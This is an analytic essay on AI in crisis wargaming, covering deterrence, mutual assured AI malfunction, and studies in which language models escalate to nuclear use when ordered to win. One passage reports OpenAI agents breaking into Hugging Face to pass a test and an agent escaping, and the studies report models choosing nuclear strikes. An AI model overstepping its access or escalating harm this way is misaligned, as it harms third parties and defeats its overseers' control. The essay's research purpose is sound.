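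There is some support for the idea that steps survive even in a nuclear war. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of AI-run simulations of wars involving the United States, China and, in one scenario, Russia. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose a regional war, well before its national survival was in danger, and their use often stayed limited. Keay's tabletop exercises with people pointed the same way. But the AI model had received military doctrine and lessons from earlier wargames, so some agreement was likely from the start. Other AI players have behaved very differently, using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Kenneth Payne's simulations, according to War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

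For crises between states, designers can keep the escalation ladder if they add cyber and AI rungs and let the two sides disagree about the order of the rungs. They should not expect the ladder to keep players safe, since the players in Proud Prophet followed existing doctrine to a catastrophic war. A crisis with a runaway AI agent needs a different structure because the agent does not match Blue's moves or look for a compromise. Blue's choices are steps in containment, such as disconnecting one server, then a data centre, then a region's networks, and each step mainly increases the harm to Blue's own population.

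### How long leaders have to think

Kennedy had almost two weeks to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders in the next crisis may have much less. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses that crisis and two others to ask what might have happened if AI had made the decisions:

- In 1962, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy.
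- In September 1983, Soviet sensors mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation.
- In November 1983, Soviet forces prepared real nuclear weapons in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind.

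In each case, an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended escalation. Brookings concludes that leaders should never let AI decide to start a nuclear war, as Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024. It applies the same rule to conventional attacks on nuclear weapons, because an air strike on Cuba might also have led to nuclear war.

The examples are a fair warning about machines that follow doctrine too closely. They do not show that people are safer than AI in general, because Brookings chose crises in which someone's good judgement helped prevent war. People also came close to causing war, as when the captain of a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. Engineers could also build Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack into an AI system. Brookings accepts that very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than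 some humans would have, and sees a role for AI as a check on human decisions.

Few governments appear eager to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the more immediate concern is how AI affects the people who make that decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that it could speed up a crisis and flood leaders with information. Keating describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI system then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The reassignment is efficient, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

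In RAND's 2020 wargame, fast autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. This is some evidence that speed can cause unintended escalation, but it comes from a single exploratory game.

Human approval helps only if the person has time to assess the decision. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) cites reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The reports come from six unnamed intelligence officers and remain largely unverified. If they are right, officers formally approved each target but had little chance to judge whether the system's suggestion was correct.

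So far, wargame players have been more suspicious of AI than this. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, ran a tabletop exercise for the US State Department on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Players trusted advice from people more than from machines. In the Hoover session that Keating joined, every group insisted on human approval however dangerous the crisis became. Such caution would have helped Petrov, but it could also lead officials to ignore a correct warning. Players may also be more cautious in a game than tired officers would be after months of using a system that usually works.

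The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the State Department exercise, ran a second one on 10 April 2025. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) reports that more than 60 officials, technical experts and others spent a day considering four scenarios: an "AI Stability Zone", an "AI Arms Race", "Human Controlled Stability" and "Asymmetric Instability". In each, they discussed AI's role in warning of attacks, choosing targets and advising commanders. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir took part. The institute's head, Philip Reiner, said afterwards that the people who operate nuclear command systems were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrusted the data, but that AI was likely to enter many parts of these systems anyway. Reiner also said that governments still lacked ways to signal to one another about it. As in the Canadian workshop,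 nobody had to make decisions under time pressure.

AI could also allow more time to respond by detecting an attack earlier. Johnson doubts that this would make crises much safer, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis's comparison to a game of chicken, where better brakes don't make the game safer because the drivers go faster.

Wargame designers can have events in an AI crisis unfold at different speeds. Autonomous weapons may fire on each other before anyone can intervene, while investigators spend days finding out who was behind a cyberattack. If the fighting will be too fast for leaders to control, they make their real decision beforehand, when they set the weapons' rules. Players already make that decision in the first move of the Hoover game. Designers could go further and prevent players from changing those rules once the fighting starts.

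### Whom a threat can restrain

AI changes both parts of the simple deterrence calculation. If a government has a 60 per cent chance of identifying an attacker, and a 50 per cent chance of retaliating once it does, the attacker faces a 30 per cent chance of punishment. That may still deter a state that fears a nuclear response, but a criminal gang expecting only sanctions might decide the attack is worth the risk.

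Deterrence works even less well against an AI agent acting on its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and no foreign government could have deterred them by threatening OpenAI or the United States. Governments can still threaten the developer with fines or the loss of its licence, which may persuade it to secure the next test, but this has to happen before an agent escapes.

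Automation might make some threats more effective. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible if Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. A state that automates its threat is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Automation raises p in the calculation, but also the chance of a nuclear war by mistake. Answering a survey is much easier than abandoning an ally after a week of argument with colleagues, so the experiment is better evidence about first reactions than about what a government would do.

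*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike are less likely to automate them dangerously. However, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, based on a 580-player game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, suggests that misplaced certainty can cause problems as well as fear.

A game at George Mason University offers limited evidence for the Cold War assumption that firmness deters. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The human team sent ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war, and China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded. But this is only one comparison,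 between two crises that developed differently, and the human team also decided not to defend two of Taiwan's outlying islands by force. China may have backed down because of the threats, the concession or something else.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most explicit attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. The argument goes as follows:

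1. A country that built and controlled superintelligent AI might be able to dominate all the others. If it built the AI and lost control, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone.
2. Rival countries would therefore see such a project as a threat to their survival, whether they expected it to succeed or fail.
3. They could stop it. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
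4. A country that expects this response has little to gain from racing ahead, so the major powers restrain one another.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments agree on an escalation ladder, build large data centres away from cities and make their AI projects easier to inspect.

The resemblance to MAD is partial:

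| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the response | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the AI project |
| When it comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What keeps the threat credible | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that remain vulnerable |

MAIM relies mainly on making a rival's AI project fail, whereas MAD relied on punishment. Under MAIM, a very large prize can therefore make racing worthwhile even if sabotage usually works. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 100 units and would lose 5 if rivals destroyed its project. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the expected gain from racing is 10 and the expected loss is 4.5, so the government still has reason to race. Nuclear deterrence worked with a small chance of retaliation because the potential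 losses were so large, but when the prize is this large, MAIM requires sabotage that almost never fails, unless the government also fears losing control of the AI or starting a wider war.

The critics focus on the third step. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to tell how close a rival is. Chip counts have the same weakness, but here the consequences are worse. A government might miss a dangerous project that depended on a new algorithm, or bomb a harmless one because its data centre was large. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to use spies as well as satellites. That would help, though spies can also be wrong about whether a project is about to succeed.

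Another objection is that AI projects advance gradually, so it is harder to tell when one has crossed a red line than when a country has set off a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that improve themselves with little human help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for a clearer line that countries would reach earlier, so that rivals have time to respond. An earlier line would be safer but harder to agree on, because it would restrict more ordinary research.

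In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably. An attack might only delay a project, and the project's owner could move the work to other sites or retaliate. A rival that expects the project to become better protected also has a reason to strike early. Secure nuclear forces had the opposite effect, because a government that knew its weapons would survive an attack was under less pressure to strike first.

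Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by defending it as imperfect but better than the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to judge a policy, but it changes the claim, because the best available strategy can still fail often enough to start a war.

Games have tested parts of the argument almost by accident. American players in RAND's Cyber Surprise were ready to sabotage a Chinese AI system, which fits the second and third steps. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side sometimes attacked the leader's project, but the prospect of attack seldom produced the restraint MAIM predicts. The teams had no inspections or agreed red lines, so Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly say that the game lacked the safeguards they recommend.

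A more direct test would have people play both sides. Blue would lead in AI, and Red would be able to damage Blue's data centres. In half the games, the teams would start with an agreed red line and a way to inspect each other's projects. The key measure would be whether Blue slowed down before Red attacked.

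## When AI models play, do their assigned objectives decide whether they escalate?

Simulated crises in which AI models make all the decisions have had very different outcomes. In one well-known study, they ended in nuclear use almost every time, while play in a smaller study stayed peaceful until the designers told one side to get its way. Together with other recent experiments, these studies suggest that an order to win makes nuclear use much more likely. But models given the same order can still behave very differently.

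### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three companies have since released newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn had three stages:

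1. **Reflection:** the model assesses the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast:** it predicts the opponent's next move.
3. **Decision:** it announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action, which can be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from a menu of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Models reached full-scale nuclear war three times, twice because the program randomly replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

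The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon. Payne's count covers every action that scores at least as high as a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats to destroy cities.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation had assigned objectives and could choose from 27 actions. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models the same Taiwan crisis as their human experts. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

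### Deadlines and rewards for escalating

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. In scenarios that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

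A known last turn can encourage aggression because nobody can retaliate afterwards or reward restraint. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests this more cleanly, with four models and 80 games under each set of rules. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games, in every game where the models knew that play would stop after ten periods, and in 42.5 per cent of games where the models could communicate.

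Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the side holding more territory on turn 15 won everything. In another, Payne told the models that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that launches a strike after reading this may simply be following its briefing.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. But a threat to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. Payne also cast one side as the aggressor in every game, and Claude used this to justify a nuclear threat: "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." Payne did not explicitly order every model to win, but the models had many reasons to act as if he had.

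### Peaceful until Red had a goal

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report a different result in War on the Rocks. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

League and Dawson tried three versions:

- In the original version, the two states avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.
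- League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

Giving the players more weapons did not make them more violent, but giving them a new objective apparently did, which makes the objective a plausible cause. However, League and Dawson played each version only a few times. A model that used nuclear weapons in half of all games would still have a one-in-eight chance of not using them in three games.

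League and Dawson's design also differs from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models had strong incentives to win, and they had to choose from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

### One model, three experiments

GPT-5.2 has taken part in at least three studies of nuclear decisions, and its results vary enormously.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a crisis. Touchent wrote the earlier rounds in advance, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and ruled out retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a particular state should do, without telling them to win.

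| Study | What the model had to do | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns, with defeat final at the end | Reached that level in 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Win in one move against a country that cannot retaliate | Launched in 100% of runs in English |
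| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use varies between games, so a rate measured in one study can't be assumed to hold in others. The two highest rates come from games in which the model had to win before time ran out, which fits the idea that objectives matter. But the studies also differ in the danger of retaliation, the number of turns and much else.

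Claude's results vary in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical nuclear level in 86 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, more than either rival. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version, never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' tests.

### Why the objective cannot be the whole explanation

Touchent gave all nine models the same instruction to win and the same scale of actions. In one version, the model's country was far ahead and would have won without a nuclear strike. In the English runs of this version, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 and three other models always launched. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so luck cannot explain a gap between 0 and 100 per cent. The objective was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models.

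Such differences may come partly from how developers train the models. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 was cautious because people had rewarded careful answers during its training, and that a deadline could overcome this caution. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, the model that escalated most was also the only one without this kind of training. Both observations fit this explanation, but outsiders cannot see enough of the training to confirm it.

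Panda and Reddie point to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about de-escalating a war or accepting defeat. To deter their enemies, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private meetings whose contents never reach the training data. A model could therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

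Touchent has some of the best evidence that language and training text affect whether models escalate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 37 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, compared with 93 per cent when instructed to reason in English, with the same objective and available actions. Touchent thinks Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may carry more associations with their victims. But most of the other models launched at similar rates in every language. The seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English also had a large effect, since Claude launched in only 40 per cent of runs without it.

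League and Dawson also saw models repeat what was in their training text. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. But training text alone does not easily explain their nuclear games, in which the players stayed at peace until Red received its goal. Perhaps models mainly learn from strategic literature how to win a confrontation, and it influences them less when nobody has asked them to win.

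A game's menu of actions can affect the result by leaving out options or making some of them unattractive. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models play a strategy game in which either can win by conquest or with nuclear weapons. Under rules that made conquest difficult, all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers made conquest easier, 28 of 36 matches ended that way.

Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions to test their own menu. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, usually by combining the listed options or attaching conditions, and only one involved nuclear weapons. A menu may therefore exclude conditional offers, which real governments often use to end a crisis. But the models had also rarely chosen nuclear use from the original menu, so a menu alone does not produce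 results like Payne's.

Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each setup ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten baseline runs to none. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

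In effect, Elbaum and Panter gave the model a second objective, so their result supports League and Dawson's suspicion. They did not measure whether the more peaceful nations achieved their original aims. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but an experiment on one small model is weak evidence for that.

### An experiment to separate the causes

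League and Dawson propose varying the goal and the type of move separately, using one model and one scenario. This gives four combinations, or cells. In two of them, the designers tell Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and in the other two the players choose their own aims. Within each pair, one cell uses a menu and the other allows free-form moves. The main explanations predict different patterns of nuclear use:

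| Main cause | Goal, menu | Goal, free-form | No goal, menu | No goal, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | High | High | Low | Low |
| Menu | High | Low | High | Low |
| Goal and menu together | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Training text that most models share | High | High | High | High |
| One model's own tendencies | High for that model | High for that model | High for that model | High for that model |

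Existing studies give a rough guess for each cell. Nuclear use was common in Touchent's study, which had a goal and a menu, and also appeared in League and Dawson's free-form game with a goal. It was rare in the study by Jensen and colleagues, which had a menu but no order to win, and absent from League and Dawson's free-form games without an assigned goal. These results match the top row of the table, but the studies used different crises and mostly different models, so a single experiment still needs to test all four cells.

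That experiment should include several models. Otherwise it could not distinguish the last two rows, or show whether an order to win affects Claude as much as GPT.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose the true rate of nuclear use is 95 per cent in one cell and 50 per cent in another. A standard formula gives the number of runs per cell, *n*, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

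*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50)² ≈ 12

The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when samples are this small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, would detect the difference about nine times in ten with 20 runs per cell. This requires 80 runs for each model, or 400 for five models. Smaller effects need many more runs, and distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 per cent would take nearly 400 per cell.

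Fifty runs per cell would be a sensible start, because researchers also want to know whether the goal has a bigger effect when there is a menu. That would be 200 runs per model, in line with League and Dawson's estimate of a few hundred. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with other crises, since even a thousand runs of one border dispute might reveal little about a naval blockade.

In the free-form cells, somebody also has to decide what each move achieves. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), AI judges ruled repeatedly on the same 378 player actions with the dice rolls fixed. They changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes the second time when they started from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when they ruled freely. If the menu cells used fixed scoring and the free-form cells used a free judge, the experiment would vary the judging as well as the move format. The same judge should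 therefore rule on written orders in all four cells, following the same rules.

### Why more runs do not reveal a model's bias

Running a model many times reduces the effect of chance. If its true rate of nuclear use is 50 per cent, the rate observed in 20 runs will usually fall between about 30 and 70 per cent, and the rate in 2,000 runs between 48 and 52 per cent.

But suppose experienced officials playing the same game would use nuclear weapons only 10 per cent of the time. The 2,000 runs would still give about 50 per cent, and would not show that the model was five times as likely as the officials to use them. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where repeated weighing gives a precise but wrong answer.

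Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with. Other models help, but they may have been trained on many of the same texts and share the same bias. League and Dawson also suggest human players, historical crises and games with a known mathematical solution. None is ideal for nuclear war. Human players know that nobody will die, and a model may have been trained on accounts of how a historical crisis ended.

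### When AI plays Red against people

An AI player can also face human opponents, in which case its instructions become part of the threat assumption. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The game's crisis, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), began when Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

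The institute's prompt gave different weights to Russian institutions, with the most weight on Vladimir Putin's regime. It also penalised actions that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The AI responded with steady pressure short of war and never made a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, for example, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

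The attachés found much of this realistic but disagreed about how to respond to it. Specialists on Russia thought the AI was too calm and methodical, without the sudden risk-taking and personal threats they associate with Putin. Wolfe suggests that the penalty encouraged caution, and that language models tend to give measured, consensus-style answers because of their training text. Panda and Reddie attribute the opposite behaviour, aggression, to training text. It could have either effect in different situations, but no one can test that explanation without a much more specific prediction of when to expect each.

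The prompt also lacked a clear strategic objective. At one point the AI proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no obvious Russian purpose. Wolfe recommends setting an objective at the start, a profile of the leader, and triggers, such as humiliation, that would make Red take greater risks.

These changes might produce a more convincing Russia, but they would also decide more of the result in advance. If the designers tell Red to escalate after a humiliation and it does, they learn only that Red follows instructions. The specialists' approval would mean that the AI matched their view of Russia, which is useful for training but does not show that their view is right. The institute could learn more by giving the attachés' moves to several versions of Red, with and without the penalty, and checking which NATO decisions worked against all of them.

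### Do these games tell us about human crises?

Panda and Reddie doubt that games between AI models reveal much about human leaders, and they consider it a category error to call such games wargames. League and Dawson share that doubt but would keep the name, partly because they expect people and AI systems to make decisions together in the future.

AI-only games can still suggest possibilities for people to examine. In the simulations that Leo Keay describes for RUSI, the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage. Keay uses them to explore how a war might develop, not to predict it. An official could ask whether the government has a plan for one of these endings. But if an ending appears in 60 per cent of runs, that does not mean it has a 60 per cent chance of happening, because the model, the prompt and the scoring all affect how often it appears.

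Direct comparisons with people are more informative. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models' choices with those of human participants who had the same options in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. Even if the choices matched closely, the comparison would need to be repeated with a different objective, because a model might choose as people do when they want to avoid war but differently from them when both are ordered to win.

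The games are most directly relevant to crises in which officials ask an AI model for advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in 24 per cent of cases about escalation the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. But an official who asks only once could get a recommendation that the model would not give if asked again, and adding that the president expects to win might also change the answer.

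## How can a finding about the world be told from an effect of the game's design?

The most direct way is to play the game again with one feature changed. If players make similar decisions when the designers change the culprit, the players' goal or the menu of options, that feature probably did not cause the result. Most exercises on AI crises have had no such comparison, so nobody can say how much the design affected their findings. People who ran and played crisis games at RAND were already arguing about this problem in 1964.

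### A dispute inside RAND

That year Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail. Levine republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because the issues still seemed relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Jones and Levine knew such games at first hand. RAND's report on its three games about crises in Europe lists Jones among the principals of the series and Levine among the participants.

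Levine wanted researchers to give up crisis games and had three main objections. First, players who spend a day on one plausible course of events, and none on the alternatives, may come to think it probable. Second, games rely on "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". The scenario departs from real events, and the players are unlike the leaders they stand in for, so a game may not even produce hypotheses worth testing. Third, people would use results as evidence when they had no such value. If a result sounded like a confirmed policy conclusion, there was "a substantial chance that it will be so read".

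Schelling replied that a game can produce things that no individual or single team can. He defined a proper game as one in which at least two groups make decisions and neither knows everything the other knows or plans. Players can misread a signal, call a bluff or frighten an opponent by accident only under those conditions. Schelling also compared a game to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew the face cannot judge how hard it is to find without showing the picture to somebody else.

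Jones defended the ersatz history, arguing that a designer could combine current disputes with future equipment. In 1964, for example, the Arab–Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus both seemed likely to still exist in 1970. Jones did not think such scenarios were perfect for choosing future weapons, but he thought they were better than some other methods, such as refighting the last war.

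Both quarrels outlasted 1970, so Jones's method works reasonably well for conflicts between governments. It works less well for AI crises, where the main uncertainty is about the equipment. A designer can read about the dispute over Taiwan in a newspaper, but can't look up what an AI agent will be able to do in 18 months. The politics can be wrong too. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why leaders use nuclear weapons in scenarios when none has done so since 1945, and whether scenarios leave out the political difficulty of the decision. A scenario in which ministers can shut down a country's data centres with one order may also leave out the political difficulty of doing so.

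Schelling's main argument still holds for games with two sides, but organisers of most AI-crisis exercises for officials cannot use it to defend them, because those exercises have one group and a second turn written in advance. The argument about the hidden face applies to these exercises, because a designer who knows that a runaway AI caused the blackout cannot judge how soon officials would suspect it. Testing how soon they would suspect it requires a briefing that gives no hint of the cause, but the first briefing in Robot Insurgency already mentioned AI agents.

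Levine's warning about evidence has held up best, because it depends only on how people read reports, not on how good the games are. It is harder to tell whether players mistake the plausible for the probable, because exercises such as RAND's 1995 cyber games had no comparison group.

### What a single game can support

One answer to Levine is to run the same crisis more than once. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe an attempt to do this at RAND, long before the recent interest in AI. They wanted to find out whether a game could test hypotheses about how superpowers manage crises. For this they needed a system for recording play for later analysis and a design that let them change key variables and "rerun" the game. Most political-military games had neither. They offered tentative hypotheses and conclusions about the method.

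*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) makes the strongest recent case that a game's findings are hard to separate from the effects of its design. A game played only once has no control case, meaning a version without the feature under study. If players with an AI adviser start a war, nobody knows whether they would have started one without it. Even games in a series often change between runs, which prevents a fair comparison. Rulings by White, the umpire team, can also bias the result.

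An experimental wargame supplies the missing control case by randomly assigning players to one of two versions. In an experiment described in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg told some groups that the aircraft in their scenario was a drone and others that it had a crew. Deploying drones led to less escalation. Because the groups otherwise faced the same crisis, the drone is the most likely reason for the difference.

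An experiment has internal validity if the differences it finds come from what the researchers changed, and external validity if the result also holds outside the game. Random assignment helps only with internal validity. Lin-Greenberg's experiment could be internally valid and still mislead a government if real leaders react to a lost aircraft differently from players.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that wargames have an advantage here over surveys. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, sets out their four reasons: games absorb players more, expert players resemble real decision-makers, players influence one another as officials do, and they face the consequences of their choices. Together these should make behaviour in the game more realistic. Tecott accepts that this may make wargames better than surveys, but doubts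 that it makes them good enough. No game can reproduce the stress of a decision that could kill millions, and a result from one "road to war" may not apply to another. Rautenbach writes that scholars have found that games produce more lifelike data, but it is safer to treat this, as Tecott does, as a proposal that researchers still have to test.

A single expert game still has uses. Panda and Reddie argue that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach a decision, so they consider the discussion afterwards essential. For example, players might explain that they ignored an intelligence report because it arrived with four others. This would show that a capable group can overlook such a report, but not how often a government would do so or that fewer reports would have helped. An official can then check whether real reports arrive in the same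 way.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain decisions, not predict them. Tecott finds this too modest, arguing that if a well-designed series of games shows that a feature makes players more likely to escalate, researchers should change what they expect in a real crisis, at least a little. That seems right, provided they adjust the odds of escalation rather than predict a particular outcome.

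### Players, action and realism

A game's result may not carry over to the real world because of who played. Senior officials are scarce, so a game that needs hundreds of players has to include other people. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports some evidence on whether this matters, from 425 online games with 1,275 players. Many were volunteers, some of them recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Having more players with degrees, knowledge of nuclear issues or national security jobs made little difference to whether anyone in a game used a nuclear weapon. However, each extra player with a national security background raised the odds of a strike with a large nuclear weapon by about 40 per cent, though this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance.

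This is weaker support for using non-experts than it appears, because the game took place on an abstract map with invented countries, where experts could use little of what they knew. A diplomat who knows how Beijing responds to protests, for example, cannot apply that knowledge to a country called Purple. Experience would probably matter more in an AI crisis with a real developer and real laws.

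Games also give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality, as League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks. People who have travelled to play a crisis game expect a crisis, and they may feel that waiting would waste the day. This bias does less harm to a comparison between two versions of a game if it affects both equally. But if nearly every group acts in both versions, any difference between them will be hard to detect. A designer can reduce the problem by adding a version in which the crisis fades if players leave it alone, and counting how many groups do.

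Simplifying a game makes it easier to repeat, but its results become less convincing as evidence about the world. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain this trade-off for the platform that Reddie and Goldblum used. They wanted researchers to be able to change one variable at a time, and they wanted a neutral game, with some options that would support the hypothesis and some that would not. To achieve this, they gave up battlefield realism and contact with professional policymakers. Rautenbach, who wants governments to fund experimental games on AI advice in nuclear crises, argues that strict rules need not make play rigid, since chess players can be very creative. But a game can allow creative play and still reveal little about how armies fight, as chess does.

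How much simplification weakens a game depends on what the designer removes. A game about whether officials trust an AI adviser can omit a detailed map, but it must include pressure from other advisers who disagree with the AI.

Even a good experiment needs others to repeat it. Reddie, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, notes that this is difficult in practice because organisations keep their data to themselves and often treat game designs as intellectual property. League and Dawson add that most of the games labelled analytic that they have reviewed lack enough control runs or a proper measure of statistical significance.

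### The same question in a game and a survey

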